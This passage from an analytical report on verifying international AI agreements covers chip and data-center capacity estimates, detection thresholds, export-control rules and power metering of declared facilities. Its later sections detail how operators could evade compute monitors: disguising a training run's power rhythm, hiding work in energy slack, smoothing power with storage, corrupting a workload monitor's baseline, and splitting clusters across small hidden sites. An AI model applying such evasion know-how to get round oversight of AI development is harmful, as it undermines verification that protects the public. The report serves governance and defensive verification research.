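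China doesn't appear to publish anything comparable. Its ministries release national totals for computing capacity but no regular survey of data center energy use, though the monitoring system behind those totals may collect much more. Company filings don't provide the missing data either. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered capacity, but ByteDance is private and rents nearly all of its space. Several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange either.

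### One site against a national total

A single site has little effect on the US national total. US demand in 2024 was about 4,090 TWh, calculated from the laboratory's figure of 192 TWh, or 4.7% of the total. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* puts growth in 2025 at 2%, about half of it from data centers, and notes that the winter was cold. The table converts these amounts into 100 MW sites running all year. The 10% error is a fairly optimistic assumption.

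| | TWh a year | Number of 100 MW sites |
|---|---|---|
| One 100 MW site | 0.88 | 1 |
| Revision of the US data center figure for 2023 | 8 | 9 |
| 10% error in the US data center figure for 2026 | 30 | 34 |
| Growth in total US demand, 2025 | 82 | 93 |
| Total US demand, 2024 | 4,090 | 4,700 |

One site would add 0.02% to national demand and 0.3% to the data center total. The laboratory has revised its estimate for 2023 by more than that. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) quotes the laboratory's earlier figure of 176 TWh. The new report implies about 168 TWh for the same year, a reduction equivalent to nine such sites.

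If a national electricity figure has a 10% error, undeclared sites would have to draw about 3.4 GW in total to be noticeable. With NVIDIA's Rubin chips, that much power would run about 6 million H100e, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the capacity available to China at the end of 2025. For China, 10% of the projected 140 TWh would be 1.6 GW, or 16 sites drawing 100 MW each, but nobody has shown that the Chinese figure is close to that accurate.

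A more precise shipment-based estimate of electricity use would still omit any equipment missing from the shipment data, such as smuggled chips. Adding up the electricity use of individual facilities would also omit sites that nobody has found. Only metered electricity could provide independent evidence, but utilities' sales may leave out power that a site generates for itself. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. It also reports that open electricity data policies cover only 10% of the world's consumption.

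National totals can still rule out very large claims. The projection for the end of 2026 is about 3.5 million H100e inside China. At Horinger's 2.1 kW of IT power per H100e, they would need about 7 GW. If all 24 GW in SemiAnalysis's count were IT power for similar hardware, it could support 11 million H100e. A much higher estimate would require more efficient chips or many data centers missing from the count. But the actual number could be double the projection and still be well below 11 million.

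Regional figures can reveal more than national ones because a data center makes up a larger share of a smaller total. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026) reports that data centers' share of the state's electricity use rose to about 23% within a decade, and that they accounted for 96% of the growth in its power sales since 2020. In a region like that, an analyst could compare the growth in metered sales with the list of declared sites and have little growth from homes and factories to subtract.

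## What would an inspection regime need these numbers for, and how accurate must they be?

A 10% error in the US data center total could hide 34 sites of 100 MW each, but whether that matters depends on what an inspector uses the figure for. Estimates of computing capacity could serve four purposes. Negotiators need them to set the size of cluster or training run at which the rules begin to apply. Once each country has declared its hardware, inspectors need an outside estimate to judge whether the declaration is complete. They also need estimates to choose which sites to visit and, in later years, to notice if a country's capacity grows faster than its declarations.

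Checking the declaration demands by far the most accuracy, because the inspector is looking for a small difference between two large numbers.

### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) splits verification into two problems. The first is to check that declared uses of AI chips were what the developer said and that the rules allow them. The second is to check that the declarations are complete. A country could leave something out by running undeclared work on a declared cluster or by not declaring a cluster at all.

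Most of the estimates described so far help only with finding undeclared clusters. An inspector can use them to infer that hardware may be missing from a list, but can learn very little from them about what a known cluster is computing. Even for finding undeclared clusters, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements to six more reliable approaches, including security features inside chips, whistleblowers and national intelligence.

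A country that wants to cheat will probably choose the check it is most likely to evade, so the regime is only about as good as its weakest check. The country could also split a violation evenly between two places, such as a small hidden cluster and some unreported work on a declared one. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting each check's threshold at half the size of the violation that matters.

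### What to count, and from what size

The main proposals all count chips but differ on how small a cluster must be for inspectors to ignore it. Baker and colleagues' proposal covers clusters with the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, and work that would occupy such a cluster for several months. They think a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, since frontier developers were already near that scale in early 2025.

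*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions. One is that developers will be able to train a large model across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, rules on AI development would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence to show another state's investment in computing and power only in broad terms.

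The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, similarly worries that monitoring only large data centers would give cheaters a reason to spread their training over smaller ones. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification recommends tracking chips instead, partly because only a few companies can make them. For now it would leave out most ordinary processors and most graphics chips made for other uses, but it gives no minimum number of AI chips.

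The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the total number of AI chips, their energy use and their location among the things inspectors could verify. But the reporting system it describes would at first cover only large training runs. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training, and the company supplying the computing power would check the notification before granting access. The brief doesn't say how large a run would have to be to require notification.

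Much of this disagreement is about how well distributed training works. If it works poorly, an inspector can concentrate on sites big enough to see from space. Otherwise, the inspector has to add up chips wherever they are, because the size of a site is a poor guide to what its owner can train.

### Stock accounting

The sum behind a completeness check is simple:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed

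*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests ways to get some of these numbers. Inspectors at chip factories could find out how many chips each factory makes. Customs records could then show where the chips go, and a surge of imports far beyond what a region's declared sites need would be a warning sign. The paper cautions that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

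Subtracting declared and destroyed chips from total sales turns a modest percentage error in the sales estimate into a much larger percentage error in the remainder. Suppose chip makers have sold 42 million H100e, as the trend suggests for September 2026, and owners declare 36 million and document the destruction of 1 million. That leaves 5 million unaccounted for. If the sales estimate could be 10% too high or too low, the true remainder could be anywhere from 0.8 million to 9.2 million.

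Some of the remainder would also have innocent explanations. At the end of September, between 5 and 16 million H100e had probably been sold but not yet switched on, so a declaration that listed only running chips could explain the whole gap. If 5% of chips had failed without being recorded, that would explain another 2.1 million. The rules would have to require owners to declare chips in warehouses and keep proof of every chip they scrap.

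### How much hardware does one training run need?

To say how large a gap matters, the parties need to decide what someone could do with the missing chips. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, done in 100 days on H100s with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation:

chips = operations ÷ (speed × utilisation × time)

= 10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s)

= 29,000

That is 0.2% of the 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate. The stock has grown since then, and the same amount is now about 0.07% of it. In the third quarter of 2026, chip makers were selling that much capacity about every seven hours.

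The number of chips depends heavily on the hardware and the precision. The table keeps the run, the utilisation and the 100 days the same, though real utilisation may well be lower at 8 bits.

| | Chips | H100e (8-bit rating) | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit training | 29,000 | 29,000 | 43 MW |
| H100, 8-bit training | 15,000 | 15,000 | 21 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit training | 7,200 | 64,000 | 26 MW |
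| Rubin, 8-bit training | 1,700 | 15,000 | 6 MW |

In the last case, the whole run would fit in 23 Rubin racks. A developer willing to wait 200 days would need half as many chips.

A lower threshold would make the search harder still. A limit of 10^25 would require inspectors to look for clusters of about 2,900 H100s.

Some developers are considering limits that don't count operations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. In reply, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, shared the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after that first stage, but he saw three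 drawbacks to basing a limit on it, including that it doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning. No one could check loss by counting chips or megawatts, either.

A large developer would not need a hidden cluster to do a run of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100e in December 2025, so the 29,000 needed for the run would have been about 2.5% of its capacity. For companies of that size, undeclared work on declared chips may be a more serious problem than hidden clusters, and even a perfect count of the world's chips would not reveal it.

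### The accuracy a completeness check would need

Suppose the inspector knows exactly how many chips owners have declared and how many they have destroyed, so the only error is in the estimate of chips made. Assume this error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. An inspector who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm should raise the alarm when the estimate exceeds the total declared and destroyed by more than 1.645σ. The inspector then has a 95% chance of detecting a hidden stock of 3.29σ, which is another 1.645σ above the alarm level. The chance is lower for smaller stocks.

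A 90% interval extends 1.645σ either side of the estimate, so an inspector can reliably detect a hidden stock only if the stock is at least twice the interval's half-width. To detect 29,000 hidden H100s, the inspector needs an estimate with a 90% interval no wider than about ±14,600.

| | Best estimate (H100e) | 29,000 as a share | Accuracy needed | Evidence of current error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
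| World, January 2026 | 15 million | 0.2% | ±0.1% | 7% too low in the check against NVIDIA |
| World, September 2026 | 42 million | 0.07% | ±0.035% | Probably worse, since it extends a trend |
| China, end of 2025, with rented chips | 2.8 million | 1% | ±0.5% | 90% interval of −36% to +71% |
| Horinger campus | 81,000 | 36% | ±18% | 90% interval of −56% to +74% |

An error of 7% in the world total is about 70 times too large. It amounts to roughly a million H100e, enough for 36 of these training runs at once. Making separate estimates for each country or site helps, but not enough. Even at Horinger, a single campus that analysts have studied closely, the uncertainty is larger than the cluster the inspector would be looking for.

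Accepting a greater risk of missing the hidden cluster wouldn't make the method work either. Even if the parties accepted a 50% chance of missing it, the January total would have to be accurate to 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If they wanted the buffer that Baker and colleagues suggest, the total would have to be accurate to 0.05%.

By the same rule, with an error of 10% on a stock of 15 million, an inspector could reliably detect about 3 million hidden H100e. In 100 days those chips could perform 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many as the run in the example.

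### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate around 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. A 1% measurement error there would amount to about 80 kg a year, enough for ten bombs.

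By the same rule as for chips, detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium in a year would require accounts accurate to 0.05%. Closing the accounts every month reduces the error, since 1% of a month's plutonium is about 7 kg, but a thief could take a little each month. Inspectors at large plants therefore also use cameras and seals, which don't depend on perfect measurements.

The comparison is useful for the arithmetic but misleading in several other ways. Plutonium at a reprocessing plant is mostly dissolved in liquid or handled as powder, so operators have to measure it, with some error. Chips are separate objects that inspectors can count, as nuclear inspectors do with sealed fuel rods.

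A hidden cluster can complete a run of 10^26 operations every 100 days until its chips wear out, so inspectors should consider how long it has been running as well as its size. Chips last perhaps three to six years, far less time than plutonium remains usable. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fairly stable.

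Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, raises a more basic objection. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough parity and knew that each could destroy the other. A country that thinks winning an AI race would give it a lasting monopoly may have no comparable reason to accept limits. Daley therefore uses arms control's methods to think about AI verification but does not adopt its strategic logic.

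### Counting chips instead of estimating them

Inspectors could count chips instead of estimating their number. Manufacturers could give each chip a serial number, a register could record every owner, and inspectors could visit data centers to check. Baker and colleagues mention such a register as one way to organize declarations. MIRI thinks in-person counts could start almost immediately with existing technology if the countries involved agreed to let inspectors in.

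This reply is largely right. Companies' own records are much better than outsiders' estimates. For example, one disclosure by Amazon lowered the estimate for its Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The UN board's brief also notes that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors at a few factories could count most new ones.

A register also makes random checks surprisingly powerful. Suppose it lists 15 million H100s and someone has moved 29,000 of them to a secret site. The inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks the owners to produce the chips. The chance that n checks all miss the hidden ones is

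(1 − 29,000 ÷ 15,000,000)^n

which falls to 5% after about 1,500 checks. So 1,500 checks could do what a statistical estimate could do only if it were accurate to 0.1%.

But the records would have to be very accurate. If 5% of the chips had failed and their owners had discarded them without reporting it, the same 1,500 checks would turn up about 75 chips missing for innocent reasons and three that were hidden. The inspector would have to investigate all 78. Owners could also try to pass off one chip as another by copying the other chip's serial number, so inspectors would need to examine the hardware as well as the label.

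Chips that makers sold before the register began are the harder problem. At the current growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, their share of the world total would fall to 38% after one year and 15% after two, but the number whose whereabouts are uncertain would not shrink until they wore out or someone found them. If inspectors could not trace the owners of 10% of the current stock, the missing chips would amount to 4.2 million H100e, enough for more than 140 training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

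Estimates based on revenue, memory supply and customs data would still be useful for checking the register. They could show that a manufacturer had left out a whole product line or that a country had registered only half its imports, but not that the register was complete to within a few thousand chips.

### Tasks that need less accuracy

Choosing which sites to inspect requires much less accuracy. The worked example for a 100 MW site gave an uncertainty factor of about 1.6 either way. If two sites have independent errors of that size, the estimates would rank them correctly 99.7% of the time when one has three times the capacity of the other, and about 85% of the time when it has 1.5 times the capacity. An inspector with time for 20 visits could therefore choose sensibly among known sites, but the ranking would omit any that had not been found.

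Rough figures are also good enough for choosing a threshold, because the main question is how many sites the rules would cover. Epoch AI's 96 large sites have about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so an agreement limited to sites like these would miss around half of it. Lowering the threshold to 1 MW, the cut-off in the proposed US survey, would probably add more than a thousand sites in the United States alone, though many of them will have few or no AI chips.

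Growth is easier to estimate than the total because a constant bias cancels out. If an estimator always counts 15% too few chips, the growth rate will still be right. But this only works if the method stays the same. China's official total suddenly doubled, probably because the count was widened, and an inspector could easily have mistaken that for a burst of construction.

Growth figures can arrive too late to warn of a training run. A 100-day run would be over before annual electricity figures appeared, and it could finish before chip makers had published their sales for the quarter in which it began. Daley argues that a regime provides information but no warning if it discovers a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model. Sales and construction data may show earlier that a country is acquiring the capacity for such a run, but they do not reveal the run itself.

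### Who decides what is accurate enough

Arithmetic can show what an estimate would detect, but not how much risk a government should accept. Daley gives the example of the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

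Opponents of a ban could also argue that a country might cheat by muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which was difficult but possible. Wide intervals for computing capacity would invite the same kind of argument. From the same source, a supporter of an agreement with China could correctly cite the median estimate of 2.8 million H100e, and an opponent could correctly cite the upper end of 4.8 million.

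More data would narrow the interval, but governments may not want to provide it. Daley worries that chip inventories would reveal how quickly a state could mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Baker and colleagues are less concerned, because they consider declaring who owns chips much less sensitive than declaring what the chips are used for. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Their argument seems stronger for commercial data centers than for clusters that military or intelligence agencies use.

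### Capacity thresholds already in force

The United States already has an export-control rule with a capacity threshold. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced it in November as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries. The bureau had previously held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

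The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits used in each operation.

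An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, or about 86 Rubin chips at their 8-bit rating. Multiplying by the number of bits largely avoids the dispute over precision that affects H100e, since an H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16.

In 100 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. They would need only 1.1 MW of IT power, and the Rubin chips would need 0.3 MW. Both loads are too small for even the proposed US survey to cover. Satellite images and national electricity totals would be almost useless for enforcing a threshold this low. The rule relies instead on what suppliers and data center operators know about their customers.

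Morrison Foerster reports that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and work as a unified whole. An operator that splits a cluster between sites may therefore have to count them together. The rule also covers chips that were first put to a permitted use and later switched to serving these customers.

Another American rule, from January 2025, shows how a capacity limit can apply to a whole country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a quota for many countries of 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 high-end chips. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

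Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), exporters may send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a given chip as they have shipped for use in the United States. CNAS (2026) estimated that this would allow up to 850,000 H200s, assuming that NVIDIA had sold 2 million and that 85% had gone to American customers. If the American share were 72%, the limit would be 720,000. The difference of 130,000 chips is enough for four simultaneous runs of 10^26. NVIDIA can calculate the limit from its own shipping records, but anyone without access to them would have to estimate it.

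## What can power readings show inside a declared facility?

An inspector allowed into a data center can learn much more than one who has to rely on satellites and sales records. If a state declares a site and agrees to let inspectors install electricity meters there, they can use the total energy consumed to calculate an upper limit on how many operations the chips performed. Changes in power from second to second also give clues about the kind of work the chips were doing.

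### An upper limit on operations

Every operation costs energy, so Wasil and colleagues suggested converting a site's energy use into an approximate number of operations:

maximum operations = energy used × operations per joule

A site that draws 100 MW of IT power for 30 days uses 72,000 MWh, or 2.6 × 10^14 joules. An H100 can perform 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second and accounts for 1,454 W of IT power, which gives 6.8 × 10^11 operations per joule. The site could therefore perform at most 1.8 × 10^26 operations in the 30 days, or about 7 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. If the 100 MW covered only the servers, and not the switches and storage, the figure at 40% utilisation would be 8 × 10^25.

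The meter doesn't measure utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1% to around 90%. If an agreement capped training at 10^26 operations a month, this site would comply at 40% utilisation and exceed the cap at 57%, and the meter reading might be the same in both cases.

The chip type and precision matter even more.

| 100 MW of IT power for 30 days | At 40% utilisation | At full rated speed |
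|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.7 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 5.0 × 10^26 | 12.6 × 10^26 |

Inspectors can check the chip type visually, but the operator can change the precision from one hour to the next. Even the figures in the last column are too low to be safe limits, because busy servers may draw only 76% of their rated power.

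The limit can still rule out very large violations. With that correction, the H100s could have performed at most 4.6 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits, so the site can't have completed a run of 10^27 operations that month. The energy total can't show whether it completed a run of 10^26.

### How much undeclared work could fit?

Inspectors will often want to know whether a site did anything beyond its declared work. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check, one of which counts chip-hours:

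chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose the operator of the H100 site declares 5 × 10^25 operations. That work would account for 71% of the site's chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but only 57% at 50% utilisation. A cautious inspector would assume high utilisation, so that an efficient cheater couldn't use the spare chip-hours secretly. But an honest operator with inefficient software would then seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators improve their efficiency, which would also lower their electricity bills.

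Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work an energy reading leaves room for. On an NVIDIA A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Precision accounted for most of that range, but even at 16 bits the cost varied twofold, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. An operator could therefore run the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on something else:

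hidden operations ≤ (range in energy of declared work + range in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the machine's spare capacity. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of capacity and leaves 58% free. Since 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, hidden 8-bit work could reach 1.16 times the machine's entire 16-bit capacity.

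That is a theoretical maximum, and real schedules may never reach it. In a test, though, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity in a run that matched the energy use of an honest one, so energy alone is a weak check. The table shows how the maximum falls as the inspector learns or assumes more. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Maximum hidden work, as a share of capacity |
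|---|---|
| The declared work ran at 16 bits | 116% |
| Its energy cost, from running it again on trusted hardware | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as real AI work they measured | 7.1% |
| The chip stayed warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, because chips use less energy per operation at lower voltages. No method of checking the clock speed is ready to deploy, and without one the maximum stays near 100%. The third row is an assumption about what a cheater would run, based on two test workloads.

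Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and gave no formula for a whole site. If the 5.9% figure applied to the 100 MW example, an operator could hide about 10^25 operations a month, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in ten months.

### The rhythm of training

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next step. Power drops by around 30% during the exchange, and the cycle takes about a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* quotes Meta's report that training Llama 3.1 caused swings of tens of megawatts across the data center. When chips serve users instead, their power draw follows demand. Requests start and finish at different times, so the combined load usually has no regular cycle.

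*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this beat in simulated power readings from a whole site. Its program splits a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly. The program found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Simpler tests that looked for a fixed frequency failed when the beat drifted, which happens when a few slow chips delay the rest.

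The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Hourly totals are enough for the energy limit, but they would not show the pattern.

Other researchers have measured closer to the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around one chip's power cables so they didn't have to trust the chip's own reports. Both teams trained a program on labelled examples of training, serving and other work.

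In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe but recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. He notes that earlier studies identified jobs on supercomputers from their power draw, but assumed the operator had nothing to hide.

| Study | Test data | Undisguised work | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|---|
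| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, with some disguised runs included | 43–87% for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings, one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% for the hardest, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours, one H200 | All training flagged | All 188 hidden episodes |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site, 200 recordings per test | At least 96% of training detected | 27% per five minutes for the hardest, 87% over a day |

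All four studies tested disguised training, but the researchers designed the disguises themselves. None tested a working data center whose operator was trying to mislead them. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips. The only site-level result is a simulation, and its model of serving has not been checked against real measurements. Kimpson's perfect score should be read with some caution because his tests left out the kind of disguise that had worked best against the other two chip-level methods.

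The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%. The most effective one in the site simulation made the rhythm irregular. In a small test on real training, using it required 93% more computing to reach the same result. That is a substantial deterrent for a company racing competitors, but perhaps not for a government with spare chips.

False alarms are a serious problem at large sites. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is good for a single chip. The 100 MW site has about 68,800 H100s, so the same rate would produce roughly 7,800 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating anything.

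### Power smoothing

Grid operators dislike sudden swings of tens of megawatts, so a data center may install batteries or other storage to even out its load. With enough storage, a meter on the incoming supply would show a flat line during training. The storage doesn't slow the training. A flat line isn't evidence of cheating, because the owner may have installed the equipment at the utility's request.

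Partial smoothing is less of a problem. In the simulation, removing half of the swing at the training frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points, but removing 90–100% of it could cut the rate to 45–63%. If storage flattens the load completely, Kimpson and colleagues propose a second meter between the storage and the chips. A meter on the storage itself would also work, since the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meters have to go there too.

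Smoothing hardly affects the energy limit. Storage shifts the timing of the power draw by a few seconds and wastes a little energy, so the monthly total barely changes.

### When serving looks like training

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, receives scores for them and then updates its weights. Much of this work is the same as serving users. The disguise that caused the most trouble for Rahman and Tajdari and for Gargiulo and Kulp similarly scattered small updates through a lot of ordinary serving. A reinforcement learning run could therefore be hard to recognize as training even if nobody meant to hide it.

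Inference can also be mistaken for training, because processing a user's prompt or answering a large batch of questions overnight is heavy, steady computation. When Kimpson applied a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to his own recordings, it labelled all of the prompt processing as training. This was the version they had made more robust to disguised runs. Their ordinary version made this mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one of the disguised runs entirely.

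Kimpson's approach partly avoids the problem by checking whether the work matches what the operator declared, instead of whether it is training. The inspector has to record every permitted workload in advance, over several days. In one test, recordings from a single session led to false alarms on 29% of the same work on other days. He studied only one small model, so it is unclear how this would work at a company that serves dozens of large models and updates them every few weeks.

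The recordings must also contain only permitted work. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can learn to accept training. It then raises no alarms, just as a working monitor would at a compliant site. Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made and occasionally run known training to check that the monitor reacts. That training has to resemble what a cheater would run, because a corrupted monitor may still detect more obvious training and pass the test.

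Even with a perfect classifier, inspectors could answer only some of the questions an agreement might raise. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that total operations and the split between training and serving reveal little about whether an operator is following rules on which models may run and for what purpose. It proposes devices on the network cables that record the data passing between machines. The operator keeps the records, and the inspector receives only a short code computed from each one. If the operator altered a record, it would no longer match its code. The inspector can later choose records at random for checking in a sealed-off computer.

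Power, network and chip records have different weaknesses, so combining them makes cheating harder. Chip readings are detailed, but the operator's software could forge them unless the hardware protects and signs them. Network devices are of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the inspector has no key. A power meter gives much less detail, but it doesn't rely on the operator's chips or software. There is some evidence that network data helps. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, and they credit part of this to the traffic between those chips.

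### Where the meters would go, and who would own them

A few meters on the incoming supply would cover the whole site, but inspectors would have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters on the power distribution units that feed each server. The 100 MW site would need about 8,600 of these meters if each server held eight H100s. Measuring every chip would take 68,800 sensors and might require changes to the servers.

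More detailed readings also reveal more sensitive information. Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving, and the nine chip readings it uses don't include a model's weights or training data. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical signals. Infrequent readings for a whole site should be much safer for trade secrets, though they could still show when a military site became unusually busy.

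Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the information that leaves the site by copying nuclear inspectors, who read instrument logs on site while the owner's staff watch. The meters would have no internet connection. In the tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the inspecting side owns the meter and chooses its specification. However, a state would hardly accept a sealed foreign device in its most valuable data centers without examining it. Both sides could instead agree on one simple, public design. The state could then take apart a random sample of the meters to look for hidden functions, while inspectors checked others for tampering.

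Cameras and sealed cases that show damage would help protect the meters. The working draft treats seals as one layer of protection, to be combined with guards or continuous monitoring, because a capable government may know how to defeat a seal. Inspectors would also need to look for power sources that bypass the meters, such as an extra cable or a generator. They could compare the readings with the capacity of the site's cooling equipment.

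A mismatch could still come from a broken sensor, a software update or a job that someone forgot to declare. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. The working draft recommends that the two sides test the system before relying on it, to learn how often it fails by accident. It also recommends that they agree in advance how much more the operator must disclose at each stage of an investigation. Without such a procedure, a cheater could blame every alarm on faulty equipment, and an honest state could face accusations over a bad sensor.

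## Could a state hide a large amount of computing capacity?

Inspectors can meter power only in buildings they know about, so a state that wanted to break an agreement might put its chips somewhere else. A secret site of several hundred megawatts would probably be discovered before long, but ten sites of a few megawatts each might stay hidden. Whether the state could get enough chips to fill them depends mostly on how well the agreement tracks chips.

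### The traces a large site leaves

Large data centers take a long time to build, and much of the work happens outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power, and describes the cooling equipment as hard to hide. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also calls data centers costly to conceal. Sites give off heat when they start up, and SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that thermal images often show this days or weeks before any announcement. However, SatVu sells such images, and its examples are sites whose owners had already made their plans public.

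Buying the chips also leaves financial records. At 2024 prices, 30,000 H100s would cost $750 million to $960 million. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments could compare those purchases with customs records.

The people who build and run a secret site could also reveal it. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million. Rewards may work less well if a government can stop its employees from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows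 about a site has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, a rate invented for illustration. The chance that at least one person does so is 63% with 200 people and 22% with 50, which is why a state would want a small staff.

MIRI's proposed agreement relies on combining such traces. Auditors would check chip suppliers, analysts would study satellite images and power use, inspectors would visit data centers, and insiders could report violations. A gap in a supplier's records could prompt a search, satellite images could narrow it down, and a visit could confirm whether chips were there. MIRI expects some chips to escape detection. One of its researchers guesses the total would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e, but says nobody knows. MIRI also assumes that governments would be frightened enough of advanced AI to accept invasive inspections.

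### Ten small sites instead of one

The opposing argument starts with how little power a dangerous amount of hardware needs. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 100 days on about 29,000 H100s, which can be rounded to 30,000. The table uses the power per chip from the earlier conversion and a PUE of 1.4.

| | Chips | Facility power at one site | At each of ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 30,000 | 61 MW | 6.1 MW |
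| Rubin, same 16-bit speed | 7,400 | 37 MW | 3.7 MW |
| Rubin, same 8-bit speed | 3,400 | 17 MW | 1.7 MW |

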